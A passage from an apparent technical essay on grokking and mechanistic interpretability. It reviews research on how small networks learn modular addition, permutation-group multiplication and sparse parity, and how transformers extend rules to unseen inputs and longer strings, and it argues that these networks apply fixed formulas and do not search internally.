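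The extraction procedure gets about 1 in 97 answers right when applied to random weights, so it doesn't produce this result by itself. It also works on networks that were trained on clean labels and have just finished memorizing their training data. Those networks scored 0% on held-out pairs, and the versions built from their waves scored 85%.

Swaroop's conclusion that grokking sharpens an algorithm already there goes a little too far, because the extraction adds a lot that the network lacks. It gives every wave a perfect shape and the same height, and removes the neurons' offsets. When Swaroop kept the learned heights and offsets, the networks extracted just after memorization scored only 37% to 63%. The trained networks contained most of the right frequencies and phases, and someone who already knew the solution supplied the rest. Even so, a network's weights can hold much of a general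 rule while it fails on nearly every new input, so that failure doesn't show that the rule is absent.

### The same rule without a trained network

The mechanism is simple enough that Gromov could write the weights by hand for a two-layer network whose hidden neurons square their summed input. Neuron k has input weights cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) for the first number n and cos(2πkm/p + φ₂) for the second number m. Its output weight for answer q is cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). The phases are random, except that φ₃ must equal φ₁ + φ₂.

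Squaring and multiplying these waves produces a sum of many other waves. The phases cancel in one of them, so it depends only on n + m − q. When q is the correct answer, this wave has the same sign in every neuron, so its contributions add up. The other waves keep their random phases and mostly cancel each other, and they cancel more completely with more neurons. When Swaroop tested this construction for addition modulo 97, it scored 20% with 16 neurons, 96% with 64, and 100% with 192.

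Gromov also trained networks from random weights and found that they ended up close to the handwritten solution. Their weights were periodic, and the difference between φ₁ + φ₂ and φ₃ clustered tightly around zero. A small change to the formula gives weights for other tasks, such as n² + m². Gromov could not find a formula for multiplication, although networks learned that task too.

The handwritten network is a useful control because we know everything that went into it. It gives correct answers for pairs it has never processed, and nobody gave it a search procedure or a goal. Trained networks end up with nearly the same weights, so their success on new pairs is no better evidence of search.

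A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also gives a mathematical reason to expect these waves. It covers two-layer networks whose hidden neurons square their inputs. If such a network has at least 4(p−1) of these neurons and maximizes the margin (the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one) over the whole table, it must consist of single-frequency cosines whose input phases add up to the output phase, and it must use every frequency. The solution to this optimization problem is therefore a fixed formula, though the theorem doesn't prove that ordinary training finds it.

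In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) provided another control by replacing neural networks with kernel machines, which predict an answer from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. Their procedure does not use gradient descent. It calculates an exact fit to the training data, measures which input features affect the predictions most, gives those features more weight, and repeats.

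These machines grokked too. On arithmetic modulo 61, accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then jumped to 100%. The training loss was zero in every round, so it could not be used to predict the jump. Over the same rounds, the table of feature weights gradually became more regular, until each entry depended only on the difference or the sum of two numbers modulo 61. Given a random table with this regularity from the start, an ordinary kernel machine learned the task without the repeated reweighting.

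They also proved that a kernel machine with a suitable table of this type computes the same trigonometric algorithm. Unlike the experiments, the proof assumes the full set of examples and a separate table for each answer, so the machines that grokked probably match this result, but not exactly. The experiments show that accuracy on new inputs can jump suddenly because a system gradually gets better at representing its inputs, without anything like an internal planner switching on.

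### Why training favours the general circuit

Training keeps raising the correct answers' logits even after a network gets every training example right, because the usual loss keeps falling as those logits grow. Larger logits generally require larger weights, but weight decay pushes toward smaller weights.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay favours "efficient" circuits, which produce large logits from small weights. A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every extra pair. The trigonometric circuit handles extra pairs without needing larger weights. Above some critical number of examples, the trigonometric circuit is more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight to it from the memorizing circuit. Generalization is delayed because the network learns the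 memorizing circuit faster.

They tested this by predicting two effects that nobody had reported. The first was that a network that has grokked would go back to memorizing if it continued training on a small enough part of its old data. It did, and its test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The fall occurred around a particular dataset size that didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, as the theory also predicted. The second was that some networks trained on datasets near that size would end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, one with a test accuracy of 83%. These predictions make the account much more convincing than an explanation fitted to the original curve.

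Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer memorized the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the accuracy curves barely moved, but deleting the five key frequencies increasingly damaged the network's answers on the *training* pairs. The network was already beginning to use the general circuit for examples it had memorized. Test accuracy jumped only after pass 9,400, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorized solution.

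By the end of the memorization stage, one of He and colleagues' networks had already learned part of the rule, namely that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. It was right on held-out pairs whose reverse was in the training set, such as 5 + 3 when it had trained on 3 + 5, and it failed on the other held-out pairs. A randomly chosen test set can therefore make a network look better at addition than it is.

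The choice of frequencies depends largely on chance. A neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and He and colleagues show that these components at first grow almost independently. A component grows faster if it starts larger and if its input and output phases are closer to the required relation. A small lead grows quickly until a single frequency dominates the neuron. Weight decay then removes most of what remains of the others.

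This analysis starts by splitting the weights into waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data instead. If one input is fixed at x, the correct answer is the other input moved x places around the circle. Fourier waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every such move, so to a first approximation training acts on each frequency separately.

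In their equations, each frequency in a neuron has three components, one for each input and one for the output. Each component grows in proportion to the product of the other two, and weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its own size. If all three have the same size s and their phases match, each grows at a rate of Cs² − λs, where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The frequency therefore dies out if s is below λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.2, this threshold is 0.2, so a component of size 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.03, while one of size 0.1 shrinks at a rate of 0.01.

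Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence on weight decay in networks trained on 80% of the table with a tenth of the labels wrong. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and got every test pair wrong. With a decay of 0.0005, it generalized and no longer reproduced the wrong labels. With 0.001, training didn't converge. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) report that across 293 runs, stronger weight decay shortened the delay roughly in proportion.

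Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularization. Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without regularization, so whether it is needed seems to depend on the network and the loss. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does.

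Still, a version of the idea that regularization replaces memorized answers with something simpler has been tested here, and the simpler thing was a formula. To displace that formula, a circuit that searched for the answer would have had to produce larger logits from the same amount of weight.

### Choosing the highest score

Someone could accept all of this and still say that the network searches. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Read literally, this is comparing candidates at run time and keeping the best one, and cos(w(a+b−c)) looks like an objective.

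Barnett saw no reason to call his game-playing network an optimizer when its only selection was a final maximum. The modular addition circuit shows in more detail why taking such a maximum involves little search. The network scores the candidates using cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which already determine the sum, so it has to compute the answer, in effect, before it can score them. A route planner, by contrast, can measure the length of a route before determining which route is shortest.

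An ordinary program could skip the comparison and calculate the sum directly from the clock hand's position. At frequency 14, a sum of 8 puts the hand at hour 14 × 8 = 112. Multiplying 112 by 105 and wrapping around at 113 gives 8 again, and the same multiplication recovers any other sum from its position. The 113 scores are another way to convert a position on the circle into a number.

An image generator also supports this view. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained it on addition modulo 23, with the letters A to W standing for the numbers. Given pictures of two letters, it had to draw the letter for their sum. The researchers kept each pair and its reverse in the same set, either training or test, so the network could not pass the test by ignoring order. It grokked, and its activations contained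 the same products of sines and cosines, even though it has no list of scored answers to pick the highest from.

A variant with 256 different pictures for each letter comes somewhat closer to search. It starts from random noise and cleans up the picture over many steps. When the researchers gave it a picture of a wrong answer with enough noise added, it could still correct the answer. But correcting an answer doesn't require comparing it with alternatives.

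Gromov shows how to rewrite the output weights so that the network outputs a function of the sum instead of the sum itself. This changes the answer only by relabeling the same positions on the circle, so it doesn't show that the weights act as an objective. By contrast, a route planner that switches from minimizing length to minimizing tolls has to compare the routes again and may find a different one.

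If we call the maximum a search, as the broad definition allows, its objective would be to agree with a + b. That objective only restates what the program computes, as in Barnett's calculator example.

To show that the network searches in a more substantial sense, researchers would have to find a different circuit. It might propose an answer c, subtract b, check whether the result is a, and try another c if it is not. Some activations would represent the current proposal, and a separate check could reject it. If researchers changed the target of the check from a to a + 1, the network should settle on an answer that is one higher. If they disabled the check, it should accept proposals more or less at random. Nanda and colleagues' ablations are evidence against such a circuit in their transformer, because the transformer performed better with only the five frequencies left.

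Even then, the target would come from the input, as it does in the transformers that search graphs, and would not show that the network has a lasting preference of its own.

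## Networks taken apart: group multiplication and sparse parity

Modular addition is an unusually simple kind of group multiplication, because the order of the two numbers never matters and rotations are enough to represent them. Researchers again found fixed formulas in small networks trained on harder kinds, but two teams found different formulas in the same kind of network.

### Reordering five objects

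A *group* is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. The ways of reordering five objects form a group called S5, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements. Multiplying two elements means applying one reordering after the other, and the order matters. For example, if four objects are in the order 1234, swapping the first and third and then reversing the row gives 4123, while reversing before swapping gives 2341.

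The network receives two elements, a and b, as arbitrary symbols and has to pick their product, ab, from the 120 possible answers. The full multiplication table has 14,400 entries. Addition modulo 113 is the same task for a different group, in which the operations are turns of a clock hand.

A *representation* assigns a matrix ρ(a) (a square grid of numbers) to each element a, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For modular addition, the clocks are representations by 2×2 rotation matrices. The two representations of S5 that matter most here are the *standard representation*, which uses 4×4 matrices, and the *sign representation*, which uses a single number. That number is 1 if the reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Both representations are *irreducible*, meaning they don't split into smaller ones.

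### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on S5. It grokked, and they concluded that it computes the product in three steps:

1. The input weights convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden neurons multiply these matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output weights store a matrix for the inverse of every possible answer c. They score c by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

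For the correct answer, the final product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With rotation matrices, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the modular addition circuit is a special case.

In the standard representation of S5, the trace equals the number of objects that c puts in the right place, minus one:

| Objects in the right place | Number of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
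| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 45 | 0 |
| 0 | 44 | −1 |

No answer has exactly four of the five objects in the right place, because the fifth would then have to be in the right place too. The ten runners-up are each one swap away from the correct answer, so the sign representation scores them −1 and the correct answer 1. If the two representations are weighted equally, the correct answer's lead grows from 2 to 4.

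These two sets of scores explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and keeping only those scores lowered the loss on test pairs by 70%. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, 16 for the entries of a 4×4 matrix and one for the sign.

The evidence for the multiplication step is less direct. Chughtai and colleagues explained 88% of the variance in the neurons that handle the standard representation. But most of that came from the separate matrices for a and b, and only 11.3% of the variance came from their product, the part the algorithm needs. Deleting the product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.8 a network would get by guessing. Deleting the parts for a and b alone made no difference.

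Networks with different random starting weights differed in which representations they learned and how many. *Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes the theorem that the algorithm gives the right answer from the empirical finding that trained networks use it.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated this setup and disputed that finding. Their account relies on *subgroups*, subsets of a group that are themselves groups. Of the 24 ways to reorder four objects, six leave object 4 in fourth place. Combining any two of these also leaves it there, so the six form a subgroup. Following each of the six with a swap of the first and fourth places gives the six reorderings that put object 4 in first place. This new set is a *coset* of the subgroup. The subgroup has four cosets, one for each place object 4 can end up.

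Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron's input weights took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. One of their examples amounts to a test of whether object 5 ends up in place 1. The first reordering moves object 5 to some place, and the second brings the object in some place to place 1. Object 5 ends up in place 1 only if these are the same place. The neuron adds two numbers:

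| Place | Added if the first reordering moves object 5 here | Added if the second reordering moves the object here to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The total is zero exactly when the places match. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron gives a positive output, object 5 is not in place 1, and the output weights favour answers that put it elsewhere. Tests like this for all 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify the product.

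In 126 of 128 networks trained on S5, removing every neuron that didn't follow a coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected from the table. The researchers found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. They argued that the logits resemble traces because the output layer in effect counts how many cosets ab and c share. For the cosets in this example, that count is the number of objects in the right place, which is the trace plus one. A good fit to the logits therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

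Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets each neuron perform a complete test by itself. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which they say the matrix account doesn't predict. But the networks that add modulo 23 also stayed accurate after this change. A group with a prime number of elements has only two subgroups, itself and the one containing only the identity, so cosets can't explain that result.

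### Combining the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. The structure is easiest to picture with four objects at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each reordering of the objects is then a rotation or reflection that moves corners to corners, and a 3×3 matrix can describe it. For S5, the corresponding shape has five corners in four dimensions.

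Wu and colleagues describe each input weight as the result of taking one corner, moving it with the matrix for the input element, and measuring how far it then lies along a fixed direction. The weights fit the matrix account because they are combinations of matrix entries. They also fit the coset account, because the corner can land in only five positions and its position determines the weight. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any weights that fit both accounts must have this form.

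For inputs x and y, a circuit of this kind gives answer z the score

−Σ (u · Mv) × ReLU(d · (u − v))

where u and v range over the corners, d is the fixed direction, and M is the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹. For the correct answer, M is the identity. If the corners are one unit from the centre, u · v is −¼ for any two different corners, so each pair adds a quarter of its ReLU term to the score. A wrong answer moves at least one corner v onto a different corner u. For that pair, u · Mv is 1, so the answer loses the whole ReLU term instead of gaining a quarter of it. As long as d distinguishes the corners, at least one of these losses is greater than zero, so every wrong answer scores lower.

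This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation of S5 more often than another one, even though both use 4×4 matrices. The smallest set of points that the other representation's matrices permute has ten members instead of five, so a complete circuit for it needs 10² = 100 neurons instead of 5² = 25.

Wu and colleagues then tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Their program builds an idealized network from the explanation, checks it on a single input pair, which is enough because of the symmetry, and calculates how far the real network could differ from it. For 45 of 100 networks, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time needed to test every pair. For about half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of those did not match the explanation. The coset account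 alone never gave a useful guarantee.

The observations that both earlier teams had made about individual neurons held in all 100 networks, but they didn't determine how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, and got qualitatively similar results. Such interventions can refute an explanation, but consistent results support it only weakly.

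He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation or a pair that mirror each other. Each matrix of coefficients also becomes the product of one column and one row, so a 4×4 matrix can be described by eight numbers instead of 16. The output coefficients are proportional to the product of the two sets of input coefficients. In modular addition, this means that the input phases add up to the output phase. Neurons that mix representations can also be in equilibrium, but that equilibrium is unstable, and training from a random start almost never leads there.

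The proof supports the claim that neurons specialize in representations, and the simple form matches Wu and colleagues' neurons. It doesn't show that the weights must follow cosets. It applies to networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU, and relies on an approximation that holds while the logits are small. He and colleagues proved perfect accuracy only for certain groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which excludes S5. They trained on the full table, so the proof doesn't cover held-out pairs or grokking.

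### What a partial explanation can rule out

The dispute over which formula the networks use gives no reason to think that they search. Under each proposed formula, the input weights convert the elements into numbers, a layer of neurons combines the numbers, and the output weights turn the results into scores. A network with one hidden layer also has no later step in which to reject one answer and try another.

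The percentages of variance are weaker evidence than they look. In Chughtai and colleagues' network, the product of the matrices accounted for 11.3% of the variance in the relevant neurons, and the network failed without it. The unexplained 12.1% could have mattered just as much, but it can be ignored because deleting it didn't affect performance.

Deletion tests only cover the inputs that researchers run. Researchers can run all 14,400 pairs for S5, which leaves no untested inputs where a deleted component might matter. But they can run only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, so a component that seems unimportant might matter on the rest.

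Researchers also have no agreed standard for when an explanation of a network is complete. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that those who reverse-engineer networks don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Wu and colleagues' guarantees are a useful substitute because they reveal gaps that a plausible explanation would hide, although a guarantee may fail just because the proof was too crude.

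### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them. The network has to learn from examples which numbers matter. If three of 40 numbers matter, there are 9,880 possible trios. Knowing one or two of the relevant numbers doesn't help predict the label, because a remaining one can still reverse it.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of this task, and the networks grokked. To find the neurons that controlled the output, the researchers removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest input weights, until they had the smallest group that still gave the same predictions as the full network. This group shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped, ending at six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two.

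Until shortly before the jump, the average weights of these few neurons were about the same size as those of the other neurons. Their weights then grew rapidly while the others' decayed. After the jump, the small group alone reproduced the full network's predictions on the test examples.

A fixed formula for the product of three such numbers needs very few neurons. One version has eight, each of which responds to one combination of values. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is 1 when all three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A more economical version uses only the sum of the three inputs, X:

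1 + 2 ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

If all three inputs are 1, then X is 3 and the formula gives 1 + 4 − 4 − 0 = 1. If one of them is −1, then X is 1 and the result is 1 + 0 − 2 − 0 = −1.

Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. They speculate that their networks use something like the six- or eight-neuron version because the sizes match, but matching sizes are weak evidence for a particular formula. Training apparently never produced the smaller version, which needs only four neurons, and this is slight evidence against the idea that training reliably selects the shortest program.

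### Search by training and computation by the network

Finding the relevant inputs requires search, but that search happens during training. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), by Boaz Barak and colleagues, treats sparse parity as a search problem that training has to solve. Barak and colleagues showed that training makes gradual progress on this problem, even though the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, as if training had found the right set of inputs by random trial. The relevant inputs have a slightly different effect on the weight updates from the start, and training amplifies this difference before the loss drops.

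After training, the network receives a single unlabelled row of 40 numbers. The row doesn't indicate which three numbers matter. That information came from the labelled examples and is now stored in the weights. If researchers changed the rule to use a different three, the network would keep multiplying the old ones until they retrained it. A network could search for the relevant numbers at run time only if it received labelled examples along with each row.

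So the difficulty of learning a task is not evidence that the trained network searches, because a rule that is hard to find can still be easy to apply. This is also true of S5. The network learned the sign formula after about 250 passes through the data and the standard formula after about 50,000, but once trained, it uses both in a single pass through its layers.

It is less clear why the small circuit takes over when it does. Merrill and colleagues attribute the shrinking to weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews competing explanations, including work in which networks grokked without weight decay, and finds no unified account. In Leon's own experiments, which included sparse parity, a mechanism that regulates each neuron's activity helped generalization most, followed by one that makes the connections sparser.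 This suggests that sparse structure helps cause generalization, but it doesn't identify the formula the surviving neurons compute.

### Limits of the evidence from small networks

These networks are tiny, and their tasks are ideal for reverse-engineering. Stander and colleagues could run every possible input and use well-developed mathematics for the group. They still found the work difficult, and they reached a different conclusion from an earlier team with the same setup. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated measures of progress inside a network. Methods that leave half of the S5 networks unexplained will probably leave much more unexplained in a language model.

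The choice of tasks also affects what researchers find. They chose modular addition, group multiplication and sparse parity partly because each has a compact, exact rule. The results show that a network can generalize without search, but not how often this happens on tasks without such a rule. Sokoban, where a trained network appears to plan internally, is one of those tasks.

The tests on new inputs were also narrow. The parity test strings came from the same distribution as the training strings, and other networks trained on parity often fail on longer strings. As *Math for AI safety* points out, two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on inputs unlike any in their training data, depending on which algorithm each learned. The S5 table, like the one for modular addition, has no such inputs for comparing two networks.

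## Tests on inputs outside the training distribution

When the possible inputs form a finite addition table, researchers can test generalization only on entries they left out of training, so their choice of entries determines what the test can show. They usually split the table at random, which means almost every held-out sum has similar sums in the training set, often including the same two numbers in reverse order.

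### Random and structured hold-outs

He and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 23 on a random 75% of the 529 ordered pairs. Early on, it memorized the pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, and its accuracy on held-out pairs dropped from about 5% to zero. By the time it had memorized the rest of the training set, its accuracy on held-out pairs was about 70%, and every held-out pair it got right was the reverse of a training pair.

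The split explains the size of this score. About three-quarters of held-out pairs have their reverse in the training set, not counting doubles such as 4 + 4, which have no separate reverse. With doubles included, the share is 72%. The network didn't have to learn that order doesn't matter, because it uses the same weights for both numbers and adds the results, so 5 + 3 and 3 + 5 produce identical activations whatever the weights are.

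Kim and colleagues' split closes this loophole by keeping each pair and its reverse together. A structured hold-out goes further by removing a whole region from training, such as every pair in which both numbers are above 11. This region contains 121 of the 529 pairs, nearly as many as the random test set. Every number still appears in training, so the network can learn what each symbol stands for, but the reverse of a held-out pair never appears.

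The trigonometric formula would pass such a test, since it applies the same steps to every pair. But training on a table with a region missing might not produce that formula, because other rules can fit the remaining entries equally well. The network's outputs for the missing pairs then depend on which rule it learns.

### The lowest-degree rule

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained networks on functions whose inputs are each 1 or −1. They used all the inputs in one region for training and tested the networks on a region that training had left out completely. Because training covered every input in the first region, an unlucky sample can't explain errors in the second. The network's answers there depend on its design and training procedure.

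Any function of inputs that are each +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. Its *degree* is the number of inputs in the largest product. For example, the majority vote of three voters is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁·x₂·x₃), which has degree 3. When the training data omit a region of the input space, many functions fit the data exactly. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of network learn the one of lowest degree. More precisely, they learn the unique fitting function that puts the least weight on the largest products, then the least on the next largest, and so on.

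Suppose a network receives 15 inputs and the correct answer is x₁·x₂·x₃, so the other 12 inputs are irrelevant. Suppose also that x₁ is 1 in every training example. The product x₂·x₃ then gives the correct answer every time, and it has degree 2 instead of 3, so the network learns x₂·x₃. When x₁ is −1, it gives these answers:

| x₂ | x₃ | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
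| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The network is wrong on every input. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score of zero shows that the network is still computing something closely related to the answer, and reversing all its outputs would give a perfect score.

This network's error can be explained without attributing a goal to it. The training data contained no information about the effect of x₁, so two rules fitted, and the training procedure favoured the one of lower degree. An observer could describe the network as skilfully pursuing the wrong product, x₂·x₃, but as with Barnett's calculator, that description only restates the formula.

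The lowest-degree rule that fits the training data never depends on an input that stayed constant in training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves this by taking any function that fits the data and replacing the unvarying inputs with the constant 1. The new function still fits, and if the old one used those inputs, the new one puts less weight on products of many inputs. A network that learns the lowest-degree rule therefore can't recover a rule that depends on inputs that didn't vary in training.

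### Which networks do this

Abbe and colleagues proved their result for random features models, in which the hidden weights are random and fixed and training changes only the output weights. The proof assumes that the target depends on a few of very many inputs and that the activation function meets certain conditions. The tendency is weaker with ReLU. They also proved the result for two kinds of linear network that start from small weights. These networks can represent only weighted sums, so the result just means that they ignore an input that never varies.

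The evidence for transformers is experimental. In tests with 15 inputs, encoder-only transformers, in which every position can use information from every other, learned functions very close to the lowest-degree one. Ordinary multilayer networks also tended toward the lowest-degree function, but what they learned included some of the higher-degree product, and large learning rates could increase that amount.

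In the example above, a network that mixes the two rules computes

(1 − α)·x₂·x₃ + α·x₁·x₂·x₃

where α is the share of the intended rule. When x₁ is −1, this equals (1 − 2α)·x₂·x₃. If only the sign counts, the network is wrong on every new input when α is below ½ and right on every new input when α is above ½. A small change in the weights could therefore move the score from 0% to 100%.

Some transformers end up near this boundary. Abbe and colleagues trained a version in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and they removed its information about position. The task was to multiply two of 16 inputs, one of which never varied in training. When the relevant inputs were the first two and the first was fixed, α averaged 0.55. When they were the last two and the last was fixed, it averaged 0.47. In the other six arrangements it was at most 0.15. A network with α at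 0.55 would get every sign right and one with α at 0.47 would get every sign wrong, but it would be strange to say that the first has the intended goal and the second a misaligned one.

The tendency also weakens when few inputs are irrelevant. An encoder-only transformer that received only the four inputs to a product, with one of them fixed, almost recovered the full product. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought back the lower-degree answer, which is why the example above includes 12 of them.

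Low degree is not the same as a short description. In another experiment, the target was the sum of 15 products, each of three neighbouring inputs around a circle. Training left out every string in which the first three inputs were all −1. The transformer learned a close approximation to the same sum, but with x₁·x₂·x₃ replaced by

x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ + x₁·x₃ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1

This expression matches the product everywhere except in the missing region, where it gives 7 instead of −1. It is longer than the original rule and lacks its symmetry. Abbe and colleagues call the tendency a form of Occam's razor and suggest that a preference for short descriptions might often suit reasoning tasks better. The compression argument for learned optimizers assumes that training favours short programs, and their result is evidence against that assumption.

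### From missing regions to longer strings

A network trained on short strings and then given long ones also faces a region of inputs missing from its training data. Abbe and colleagues study a version with a fixed number of inputs, where the number of −1s can stand in for length because multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

Suppose the task is to multiply 15 inputs, each 1 or −1, and the training strings contain at most one −1. The lowest-degree rule that fits is to start at 1 and subtract 2 for every −1. This gives the correct answers, 1 and −1, for strings with no −1s and one −1, but for two, three and four it gives −3, −5 and −7 instead of 1, −1 and 1. If only the sign counts, the rule is right about half the time on strings with more than one −1, because its output for them is always negative. That score would look like guessing, even though the outputs follow a fixed rule.

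They trained a multilayer network on this product, either capping the number of −1s in each training input at a value from 6 to 10 or setting no cap. The lower the cap, the less of the full product the network learned and the more it relied on products of fewer variables.

### Which tasks transformers extend

For transformers that read strings of varying length, the leading theory uses a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare sums of these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, it can check whether a string has more a's than b's by comparing two counts. It can also count the positions where an earlier comparison was true. This lets it check whether a string of brackets is balanced, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets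 and zero positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones.

The hypothesis is that transformers trained on a task can generalize to longer strings if and only if a C-RASP program can solve the task. Earlier researchers proved the "if" part for an idealized learner that fits all the training strings and favours simple models. The "only if" part rests mainly on experiments.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) tested the hypothesis on regular languages, which are tasks that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading a string once. The researchers first found a procedure that determines whether any such task has a C-RASP program, so they could derive the theory's predictions without looking at the results. They then trained small transformers to predict the machine's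 state after each symbol.

In the main set of 125 tasks, the models were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. A second set had 50 more complex tasks, with strings of up to 200 symbols in training and up to 500 in testing. In both sets, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on tasks with a C-RASP program. On the other tasks, it fell rapidly, usually soon after the strings exceeded the training length. Using ten times as much training data on 100 of the main tasks didn't change the pattern.

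For each task, Yang and colleagues chose the model settings that did best on the longest strings, among those that were perfect at the training length, and their main results show the best run. The failures are more convincing because they happened despite this favourable selection. The selection makes the successes somewhat less convincing, although averages over five runs showed the same division between successes and failures. The models had no position information, and separators between symbols kept them from relying on the most recent symbol. Most language models do have position information, and Yang and colleagues note that the theory for that case would be different.

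Two of their similar tasks use strings built from different pairs of blocks, ab and bbaa in the first task and ab and aabb in the second. Only the first task has a C-RASP program, and the models generalized beyond their training data only on that task. In the second task, the partial blocks a and aab each contain one more a than b, but only the partial block a can continue with another a. Distinguishing them requires the order of recent symbols, which counts don't preserve. Counting is sufficient in the first task because every block that starts with b is bbaa.

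### Parity

The best-known hard case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's. The sparse parity networks only had to multiply a few fixed inputs, but here the number of a's has no limit. Comparing a count with a fixed number separates low counts from high ones, but parity changes with every additional a, so the obvious program would have to check for 0, 2, 4 and so on without end. No C-RASP program computes parity, and transformers trained on it have failed to generalize to longer strings in many experiments.

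*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) considers an ideal learner that always chooses the simplest rule that fits its training data. If simplicity means having the fewest states, this learner can identify any machine with c states from strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols. Parity needs two states, one for even and one for odd, so strings of up to two symbols would be enough. Transformers trained on much longer strings have enough data but still fail, because parity is not a simple rule for a transformer as it is for a two-state machine.

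A limited version of parity, in which a string must have an even number of a's and no more than 2k of them, initially seemed to contradict the theory. A C-RASP program can list all the allowed counts, so transformers should generalize to longer strings, but in earlier experiments they often didn't. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute these failures to the program's length. They prove that the number of training strings a learner needs is at most exponential in that length. The program for limited parity grows in proportion to k, while a program that checks for more than k a's grows only with the number of digits in k. This explains how the experiments could fail even if the theory is right, but the result is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that limited parity needs that many strings.

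Zetzsche and colleagues tested transformers on strings two to three times as long as the longest in training. Accuracy stayed above 93% on the counting task and a majority task. On limited parity, it was 93.1% for k = 4 and 74.2% for k = 64. For k = 16 and above, the models didn't fully learn limited parity even at the training length.

Half the test strings met both conditions, a quarter had an odd number of a's, and a quarter had an even number above the limit. A rule that checked only one condition would therefore score at least 75%, so the model's 74.2% doesn't mean that it had learned most of the rule, even though guessing would score only 50%. The score also doesn't show which condition the model had trouble with.

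### Remedies

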